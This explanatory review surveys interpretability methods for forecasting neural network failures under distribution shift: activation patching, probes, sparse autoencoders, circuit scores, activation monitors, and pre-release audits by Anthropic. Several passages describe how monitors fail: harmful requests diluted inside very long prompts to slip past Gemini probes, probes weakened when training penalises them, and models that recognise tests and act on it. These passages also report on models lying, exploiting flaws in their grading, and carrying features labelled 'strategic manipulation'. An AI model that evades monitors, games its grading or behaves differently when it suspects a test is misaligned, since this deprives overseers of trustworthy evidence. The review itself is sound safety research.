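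Their best method relies on activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* gives a simple demonstration with a network that classifies sounds. Copying the activations of one early module from a run on the sound of a vacuum cleaner into a run on the sound of rain made the network classify the rain as a vacuum cleaner.

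Huang and colleagues used this in a method called counterfactual simulation. In their first task, the model should complete "Anna and Ben were working at the school. Anna decided to give a book to" with "Ben". Earlier research had found that models do this partly by tracking whether the repeated name came first or second.

1. Using questions that the model answers correctly, find the part of its activations that carries this position. Copying that part from one question to another should change the answer to match.
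2. Run the model on a new question, and save its answer and the same part of its activations.
3. Copy the saved part into several old questions, leaving everything else in them unchanged.
4. Check how often the model now gives the name that the copied position implies. If it rarely does, the model probably reached its new answer in some other way, and the answer is more likely to be wrong.

The researchers compared this with two common alternatives. One is the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own words. The other is a linear probe trained on right and wrong answers, using the activations at the last word of the question. The table shows AUCs for seven of the ten changed settings, using the best version of the confidence score in each.

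| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Counterfactual simulation | Confidence | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names: Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| Prices: new currency symbol | 96% → 91% | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| Cities: another language | 90% → 86% | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.808 |
| Cities: unusual worked examples | 90% → 78% | 0.931 | 0.739 | 0.858 |
| Exam questions: a distracting option | 65% → 55% | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.694 |
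| Harry Potter: longer passage | 97% → 96% | 0.860 | 0.931 | 0.830 |
| Harry Potter: reworded request | 97% → 92% | 0.772 | 0.739 | 0.648 |

Counterfactual simulation was best in eight of the ten settings and raised the average AUC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Its lead was largest on the tasks where researchers best understood the model's mechanism. For the exam questions, which range from algebra to law, they knew only how the model picks among lettered options, and the lead was small.

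Some of this advantage could come from the elaborate method rather than the choice of activations. Training the same kind of linear probe on different activations tests the choice more fairly. In the six settings where the causally important activations were not simply those at the last word, probes on them had an average AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.70 for probes on the last word. This is good evidence that knowing which activations the model uses helps forecasts stay accurate when the data changes.

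The gap between the methods also depended on the size of the shift. In the city task, each question followed two worked examples, and the country they came from varied. With examples from Vietnam, which barely reduced accuracy, the best confidence score and counterfactual simulation both reached an AUC of about 0.93. With examples from Suriname, which cut accuracy from 90% to 72%, the confidence score's AUC fell to 0.74 while counterfactual simulation's stayed at 0.93. A developer who compared the two methods only on mild shifts would have seen no reason to choose counterfactual simulation, which takes more work.

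These AUCs don't translate directly into useful warnings, because the test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Suppose a check flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. If the model is right 96% of the time, then out of 1,000 answers the check will flag 32 wrong ones and 192 right ones, and someone will have to review all 224.

### Whether a useful measure has to be causal

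Huang and colleagues conclude that only features a model uses to produce its answers can reliably predict its behaviour. Li and colleagues disagree, arguing that an internal pattern is useful if it predicts behaviour, whether or not it helps produce that behaviour. They point to genetics, where researchers used correlation to link red hair to people's response to painkillers. Editing a single gene, by contrast, can disturb unrelated processes and mislead the experimenter.

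In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make a careful case for causal evidence. They distinguish three kinds of claim, and a model that refuses harmful requests can illustrate each one.

- **Association:** activations at some layer differ when the model refuses. This shows that one can read refusal from that layer.
- **Intervention:** changing those activations changes how often the model refuses the tested prompts. This doesn't show that they are *the* mechanism, or that the change will work against new jailbreaks.
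- **Counterfactual:** for one particular prompt that got past the model's defences, a specific change would have made it refuse.

Evidence for one kind of claim does not establish the next, but Li and colleagues claim only an association, and they show one. The disagreement is about when an association found in one set of networks will hold in another. Joshi and colleagues argue that nobody can say without a causal account. The drop in AUC from 0.85 to 0.73 on new training settings and the failure of the geometric markers on large transformers are examples of what worries them.

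Causal evidence has the same weakness, however, if it comes only from familiar data. Joshi and colleagues themselves cite a circuit that passed its ablation test and then proved brittle under distribution shift. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) gives an example of why this can happen. In it, a translation model's training data mention male doctors, but no female doctors and no other men. A neuron that makes the model choose masculine words might represent "doctor" or "man". Disabling it would have the same effect on every training sentence in either case, so an experiment on those sentences can show that the neuron matters but not which of the two it represents. Finding that out requires testing the model on a sentence about a female doctor or a man with another job.

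Causal importance isn't enough for a good forecast either. Huang and colleagues found activations in early layers that strongly affected the answer but were poor predictors of whether it was correct. They think the model computes these activations just as easily when it goes on to make a mistake. In the price task, for instance, a model has to represent the numbers before it can compare them, whether or not the comparison succeeds.

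Correlational measures and measures based on intervention can't substitute for each other. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), which tests whether the written reasoning of language models is faithful, compared three correlational measures with one based on intervention. Across five models and three sets of questions, the average rank correlation between the two kinds was mostly between 0.0 and 0.2. A good score on one kind is therefore very weak evidence of a good score on the other, but the results don't show which kind predicts failures better.

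An association is enough for choosing between two finished networks, provided that someone has checked it on similar networks, but repairing a network requires knowing what changing a component will do. The same goes for training networks to score well on a marker, which Chou and colleagues suggest as future work. Their correlations don't show that forcing the effective dimension up would improve transfer, and it can be high for no useful reason, as in untrained networks.

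Lee and colleagues propose that any claim about a network's internals, from either side, should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They judge that none of four common families of methods, including probes and sparse autoencoders, currently meets all three requirements. They also note that a geometric argument predicts only as well as the particular quantity it is based on. Chou and colleagues specified such a quantity, which makes it possible to identify where it failed.

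### Comparing circuits across styles of picture

The most ambitious recent attempt uses circuits, the small sets of connected components that produce a given answer. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, argue that measures which only compare activations must miss something, because two networks can have the same activations at a layer and compute them by different routes. They extract a circuit for each class in each style of picture, then calculate

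score = (average similarity of same-class circuits across styles) − (average similarity of different-class circuits).

If a network uses nearly the same circuit for dogs in photographs and dogs in another style (similarity 0.8), and quite different circuits for dogs and horses (0.3), its score is 0.5.

They tested 48 networks on PACS, a collection with seven classes in four styles. The score's rank correlation with accuracy on an unfamiliar style was 0.88, while the best of three measures that compare activations reached 0.58. The other studies of whole networks obtained much weaker results than the score did here. But the 48 networks ranged from a very simple design to a vision transformer, and held-out accuracy would probably rank such a mixed group fairly well too, since it closely tracks accuracy on many shifts.

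Banerjee and colleagues also offer a guarantee. If m is the true difference between two networks' average scores, σ is how much that difference varies between styles, and M is the number of styles sampled, the chance of ranking the two networks the wrong way round is at most

σ² / (M·m²).

With illustrative values of m = 0.1 and σ = 0.2, the limit is 4/M, so lowering it to 5% would take 80 styles. PACS has four, which gives a limit of 100%. The styles must also be a random sample of those the network will encounter in use, and developers usually lack that kind of link between old and new data.

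Even then, the guarantee applies only to the ranking by score. To extend it to accuracy, Banerjee and colleagues assume that a network with higher accuracy on new styles always has a higher average score. They prove a related statement only for networks that make no errors on any style, and rely on the experiments for the rest. The assumption is close to the claim that needs testing, so the correlation of 0.88 is better evidence for the method than the theorem.

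### What labelled data would cost instead

If a developer can get even a little data from the new conditions, it is simpler to label some of it and test the network. This takes almost no work for the bracket networks, because the nested rule labels any string automatically and ten separating strings are enough to distinguish a network that rejects 90% of them from one that rejects none, with an error rate below 0.2%. Reading the attention heads takes about as little computation, but it is less accurate and requires a collection of similar networks whose behaviour is already known. Training the whole collection of bracket networks took roughly 25 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, but nobody could train hundreds of copies of a leading language model for the same purpose.

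The geometric markers also require little computation and no new data. Each estimate uses 50 pictures from each of two classes, repeated 100 times with different samples. But to use a network on new classes, the developer has to label some pictures anyway to fit the classifier. On cars, where the accuracies of the two RegNet networks in the table differ by 9.5 percentage points, holding back 200 of those pictures for testing would identify the better network about 97% of the time. Detecting a gap of one point could take nearly 20,000 pictures, but choosing the worse network would then lower accuracy by only one point. The markers are most useful for narrowing a long list of candidates before labelling starts.

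Counterfactual simulation takes far more work and computation. Someone must first work out how the model solves the task and then locate the relevant activations, for which Huang and colleagues used 10,000 pairs of questions drawn from about 1,000 that the model had answered correctly. Checking an answer of five words or word pieces against ten old questions then takes about 50 runs of the model instead of five. Labelling 200 answers from the new conditions would give the model's overall accuracy to within about five percentage points, but would not show which later answers are wrong. Counterfactual simulation can identify individual answers that are likely to be wrong, which a labelled sample can't do directly, though a developer could also use those labels to train a probe for the new conditions. Counterfactual simulation also doesn't need examples of wrong answers, which is an advantage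 when mistakes are rare.

Circuit methods that test components one by one require a separate run for each, and *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* rates the computational demands of mechanistic methods as medium to high. It also names poor performance under distribution shift as their main limitation, which is a problem if they are to predict the effects of such a shift. Other methods estimate accuracy from unlabelled examples of the new data. Banerjee and colleagues report that their score outperformed some of these on PACS, but point out the more basic problem that even unlabelled data may arrive only after a developer has committed to a model.

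Internal measurements have the most to offer when a developer has no data from the new conditions, because there are no examples to label. They are also hardest to trust in that case, since the developer can't check whether they still work under those conditions.

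## Whether internal checks hold on new data

Researchers fit probes to activations from example inputs and train sparse autoencoders on activations from a large sample of text or images, so an internal check that uses either can fail under distribution shift for the same reason a network can. An early sign of this was that Li and colleagues' ablations affected familiar and unfamiliar strings differently.

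### How a shift can break a probe

A researcher fits a linear probe to examples with and without some property, and the probe can use any difference between the two groups to tell them apart. If all the harmful prompts are commands and many of the harmless ones are questions, the probe may partly detect whether a prompt is a question. The researcher also must choose a threshold for raising an alarm and, for a language model, a way to combine the scores of all the tokens in a prompt. Both choices can work on the training data but fail on new data.

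Google ran into this problem when Kramár, Engels and colleagues trained probes on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). Their simplest probe averages the scores of all the tokens in a prompt. Suppose that each token of a harmful request scores +4, every other token scores −1, and an average above 0 raises the alarm. A 60-token prompt containing a 30-token harmful request averages +1.5, so the probe catches it. If an attacker puts the same 30 tokens into 900,000 tokens of ordinary code, the average falls to almost −1 and the probe misses the request.

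Using the highest score anywhere in the prompt solves that problem but makes false alarms more likely in long prompts. If each token in a harmless prompt had an independent one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, 59% of harmless prompts of that length would trigger one. The researchers preferred a compromise that averages the scores of ten neighbouring tokens at a time and uses the highest average. The table shows how these monitors did on several kinds of prompt. The disguised attacks are requests that another model rewrote as stories.

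| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe, learned weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, highest score | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% | 3.9% |
| Preferred design, highest ten-token average | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
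| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

The six monitors perform similarly on short attacks, but the share of long attacks they miss ranges from none to nearly all. A developer who tested them only on short prompts would have had little reason to avoid the plain average.

Kramár and colleagues could fix the problem because they knew that users would send long prompts. Training on long prompts worked but took 22 times the resources, while their preferred design had a similar overall error when trained only on short ones. However, they report that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success rate of attackers who adapt.

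Probes are still useful because the preferred one costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model doing the same job. Sending the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Gemini achieved alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. Google now uses probes informed by this work in public versions of Gemini. These probes screen users' requests, a different task from predicting before release how the model itself will fail.

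### Choosing the shift

A probe can pass a test on new data by relying on an incidental pattern that the new data share with the training data. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe that distinguishes a small language model's lies from its honest answers. After training on 12 facts from one subject, such as geography, it scored a perfect AUC on science and history. But the lies in all three subjects followed the same template, so the probe may have detected the template rather than the lying. A stricter test would have used lies in a different form about the same subject.

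*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that deception takes forms too varied for a single probe to detect well. The best general-purpose probe raised AUC by only 0.032, while picking the best probe for each kind of deception, with hindsight, raised it by 0.108. The instructions used to produce the honest and deceptive training examples accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance. The paper recommends that developers use a probe made for the kind of deception that worries them, but this is little help against kinds that nobody has anticipated.

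Some probes do keep working on new data. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested probes that detect when a language model confuses details in its prompt, for instance by assigning one person's obligation to another. The researchers fitted each probe once, then tested it unchanged on prompts with new vocabulary, new distracting text or a different amount of interfering information. Under each change, the probe detected errors better than the model's own confidence did in all six models. Under two changes at once, it did so in five. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' finding that well-chosen activations can warn of wrong answers after a shift. In both studies, though, the task stayed the same, and the researchers knew what kind of mistake to look for.

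### What a sparse autoencoder learns from its data

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, so in principle it could find problems that nobody thought to look for. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. In simplified notation, if a is the list of activations, feature i has the strength

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · a + bᵢ),

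and the autoencoder rebuilds the activations as

â = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … ,

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i. Training adjusts the weights wᵢ, the offsets bᵢ and c, and the directions to minimise the average of

‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …).

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once, with λ setting the balance.

The training data matter because the autoencoder's loss is an average over the activations that the researchers collected. If a concept rarely occurs in their sample, giving it a feature barely reduces the loss. Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts need a larger dictionary before they get their own features. Their largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, of which 65% never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Their three autoencoders each left up to 35% of the variation in the activations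 unexplained.

A sparse autoencoder that reconstructs its input well has not necessarily found the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from known features to check which ones an autoencoder found. Three of four leading designs explained about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7–9% of the true features.

The most encouraging evidence that features survive a shift is that some found in text also respond to images. Templeton and colleagues trained their autoencoders only on text, yet a feature that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge also responded to photographs of it. Many features also responded to the same concept in different languages. Anthropic hoped that interpretability could become a "test set for safety", showing whether a model that seems safe in training will be safe in use.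 That would require the analysis to hold on data unlike the data used to develop it, as it appeared to in this case.

Photographs are very different from the text the autoencoder was trained on, but Claude 3 Sonnet accepts both and had already learned to connect them. The autoencoder could inherit that connection by finding the right direction in the model's activations. A test set for safety would also have to work on inputs that are unfamiliar to the model itself. Templeton and colleagues chose these features because they were easy to interpret, so these examples don't show how often a typical feature transfers.

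Internal checks do not always hold on new data. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which a feature for refusing requests, found in activations from chat conversations, failed on ordinary web text run through the same model. A developer who relied on that feature to monitor an agent reading web pages could have missed the behaviour it was supposed to detect.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

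If an autoencoder's features match the concepts a model uses, a probe limited to a few of those features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline made the front page. For each task, they fitted a probe to the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two answers. They compared these probes with five standard methods applied directly to the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google.

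The researchers tested whether adding autoencoder probes to the standard methods improved results. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data, first without the autoencoder probes among the options and then with them. With plenty of training data, an autoencoder probe was picked in 14 of the 113 tasks, but including these probes slightly lowered the average test score. The probes also did not help on average when training examples were scarce or when one answer was much rarer than the other. When many labels were wrong, plain logistic regression matched or beat an autoencoder probe.

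To study distribution shift, researchers changed the test inputs for eight tasks, for example by translating them or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. The autoencoder probes often did worse than logistic regression. One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence. A single feature had an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

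To check whether irrelevant features were to blame, Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank eight features by how relevant their descriptions were to the task, then kept only the top one. This raised AUC on the shifted data by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another, far less than the shift had lowered it. So most of the problem was that the relevant features stopped working. A label such as "mentions of living rooms" fit the examples it was based on but was too broad for what the feature detected. Templeton and colleagues' multilingual features show that this doesn't happen to every feature, so developers have to test each one.

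In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results on a task more relevant to safety, detecting harmful intent in a user's prompt. They trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different datasets, including jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some test prompts were harmless but looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of words in a dangerous instruction.

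An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the shifted data. Probes using about 20 autoencoder features were almost perfect on familiar data but clearly worse on the shifted data. The researchers had expected the opposite. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

They then fitted linear probes to the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations to check whether it had lost important information. These probes performed worse than probes on the original activations by only 0.0018 on held-out data, but by 0.048 on the shifted data, about 27 times as much. The autoencoder had discarded information that the probes needed on the shifted data, and the held-out test barely revealed the loss.

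The linear probe's near-perfect result under one shift did not guarantee success under another, and a probe later missed 99% of long attacks. The results may differ because Smith and colleagues avoided jailbreaks that made prompts much longer, and because they took the highest score or read a single position near the end of the prompt instead of averaging over all the tokens.

Smith and colleagues lowered the priority of sparse autoencoder research after this work and other groups' negative results. Marks, a researcher who had used autoencoders to remove gender bias from a classifier, objected that even perfect features might not make a sparse probe generalise better, because a concept like harmful intent may not depend on just a few of them. He thinks a fairer test would have people use their understanding of the features to exclude misleading ones. A member of the DeepMind team answered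 that the team had based its decision on several failed applications, and that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about.

Marks is right that a probe's poor performance doesn't prove the features are wrong. But the linear probe is still preferable for detecting harmful intent today, because it worked better and takes less compute.

The case for autoencoders is stronger when nobody knows what to look for, which is the main argument of Peng, Movva and colleagues in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2026). In the DeepMind experiment, for example, a feature that responded to question marks was unusually good at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the researchers realised that only the harmless collection contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before training any probe, which probably helped the linear probe too.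 Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a set of human and AI-written texts, where the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop. They could also find this flaw with an ordinary probe, by checking which words in a large text collection it responded to most.

### When training changes what a probe measures

A probe can also stop working because the model has changed. Developers sometimes want to penalise a model during training whenever a probe detects unwanted behaviour. This could remove the behaviour, or only the signal the probe relies on.

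*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) identifies three ways this kind of training can make a probe fail. The concept's direction can move, the concept can disappear from the probed layer, or it can remain there in a form that no linear probe can detect. Suppose, for example, that two activation values have the same sign when a concept is present (both +1 or both −1) and opposite signs when it is absent. Each value averages zero in both cases, and no straight line separates the two cases. But the product of the values is +1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, so a later layer could still use the concept.

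In most settings they tested, Fel and colleagues could detect the concept again by fitting a new linear probe. The original probe also stayed largely reliable if training did not adjust the model's weights directly to lower the probe's score. In one reinforcement-learning experiment that did adjust them this way, the model stopped exploiting flaws in its grading, but the original probe became much less accurate. A developer who kept using that probe could not have told from its low scores how much of the improvement was real.

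A probe validated on an early version of a model needs checking again on the version the developer releases. Refitting the probe requires labelled examples of the behaviour it detects, which may be hard to obtain if training has made that behaviour rare.

### Monitors that look for unusual activations

A monitor can check whether the activations look unusual instead of looking for a particular concept. *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan J, July 2026) proposes treating the activations at five points in a ResNet-50 as signals, like sound. A small second network uses their frequencies and other statistics to predict whether the ResNet-50 will misclassify a picture.

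The monitor averaged an AUC of 0.79 over three training runs on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.50 to 0.56 for most of the methods based on the network's confidence. But the individual runs scored 0.91, 0.50 and 0.96, so one of the three monitors was no better than chance. A similar monitor for the smaller ResNet-18 scored 0.52.

The evidence for the idea behind the monitor is also weak. The frequencies changed more between layers when the network was wrong, but only by 1.9% on average. With an effect that small, a wrong answer would show a larger change than a right one only about 55% of the time. Removing the frequency analysis from one of the monitors raised its score from 0.91 to 0.96, though Arunan J cautions that the two versions trained for different lengths of time.

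Arunan J trained the monitor partly on rotated, noisy and attacked images, but tested it only on errors on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The results therefore don't show whether the monitor can warn of distribution shift. The errors used for training and testing also came from the same validation set, which could have inflated the scores if any images were used for both.

Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, did compare familiar and shifted pictures. They averaged the activations that 100 images of one kind produced in the last layer before the scores, and scaled the result to add up to 1. This gives a profile Q of how activity is normally shared among the neurons. They scaled the activations for each new image in the same way to get P, then calculated

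D = Σ P(k) · log(P(k) / Q(k)), summing over every neuron k.

If there were only three neurons and the profile were (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), an image with the same pattern would have D = 0, while one with the pattern (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) would have D ≈ 0.27.

When Ponde and colleagues made a profile from pictures of Indian roads, pictures of Turkish roads had consistently higher values of D than other pictures of Indian roads. They suggest using this comparison as a simple check before deploying a network in a new place. But when they made a profile from pictures of sleeping cats, pictures of standing cats had nearly the same values of D as other pictures of sleeping cats.

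Whether the monitor succeeded on the roads and failed on the cats depends on whether the network makes more mistakes on the new pictures. If the network recognises standing cats just as well, the monitor should not react to them. If it handles Turkish roads as well as Indian ones, the high values are a false alarm. The road experiment compared only activations, so it shows that the network responds differently to the two countries' roads but not that it makes more mistakes on one country's roads than the other's. The pictures also came from public collections, and differences in how people gathered them could account for part of the gap in activations.

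Comparing averages can also miss information. Ponde and colleagues found that two language models barely separated hateful tweets from other tweets. The average distance between tweets of different kinds was only 1.2% larger than between tweets of the same kind, compared with 41% and 49% for sentences about computer science and Shakespeare. But a model's activations have thousands of dimensions, and a difference confined to a few of them would hardly affect the overall distance. A probe trained on labelled tweets might still detect it.

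Detectors of adversarial inputs have repeatedly failed against attacks designed to evade them. One of these detectors, which Nadhamuni (2021) tested in *Adversarial Examples and Distribution Shift*, used internal representations.

### What laboratories have examined before release

Anthropic has published unusually detailed accounts of examining its models' internals before release. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) was the company's first to include evaluations based on mechanistic interpretability. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic experimented with sparse autoencoder features, graphs of how features influence one another, and models trained to answer questions about activations.

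*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method, used in the same audit, that translates activations into English. One copy of the model turns an activation into a written description, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. The descriptions revealed cases where Claude treated a situation as a test without saying so, and the researchers confirmed them with other methods. The blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that the method found such cases on 26% of problems from a well-known coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations.

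That confirmation matters because a description can be plausible and wrong. Training rewards descriptions for helping to rebuild the activation, whether or not they are true. Fel and colleagues also cite evidence that written accounts of a model's internals can reflect information in the describing model rather than what the examined model represents. A stronger test is to plant a problem and see whether auditors find it. On one such benchmark, AI auditors did better with the method than without it.

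For Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic monitored activations on a large scale during reinforcement learning and studied the representations behind overly aggressive actions. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of this work, lists features that Anthropic labelled "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". If a feature with such a label is active, that is a reason to investigate but not proof of bad intent. Templeton and colleagues had already warned that a model can represent lying without lying.

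Later audits found that models were getting better at telling tests from real use. Anthropic reported that the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish the two, but that it had seen only modest effects on behaviour. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released that November, investigators used interpretability tools to review transcripts of automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, they found internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

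These numbers come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which criticises the system card for giving little information about whether evaluation awareness made the model behave better or worse. Without that information, outsiders can't tell how far to discount the audit. A developer could estimate the effect by suppressing the relevant activations and repeating the tests, but the intervention might push the model into states that never occur in normal use.

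It is hard to find a release decision that this evidence changed. The 43% figure did not prevent Anthropic from releasing Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). Two months earlier, in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. Internal findings may still have influenced smaller decisions, such as which behaviours to investigate or what to change in training.

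### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or in some medical devices, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must make them as resilient as possible to errors and faults and, where appropriate, guard against attacks such as adversarial examples. As passed in 2024, the Act applied these rules to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, and to AI in products already subject to certain EU safety laws a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The article does not require evidence about a network's internal representations, so a provider could try to meet it with behavioural tests alone.
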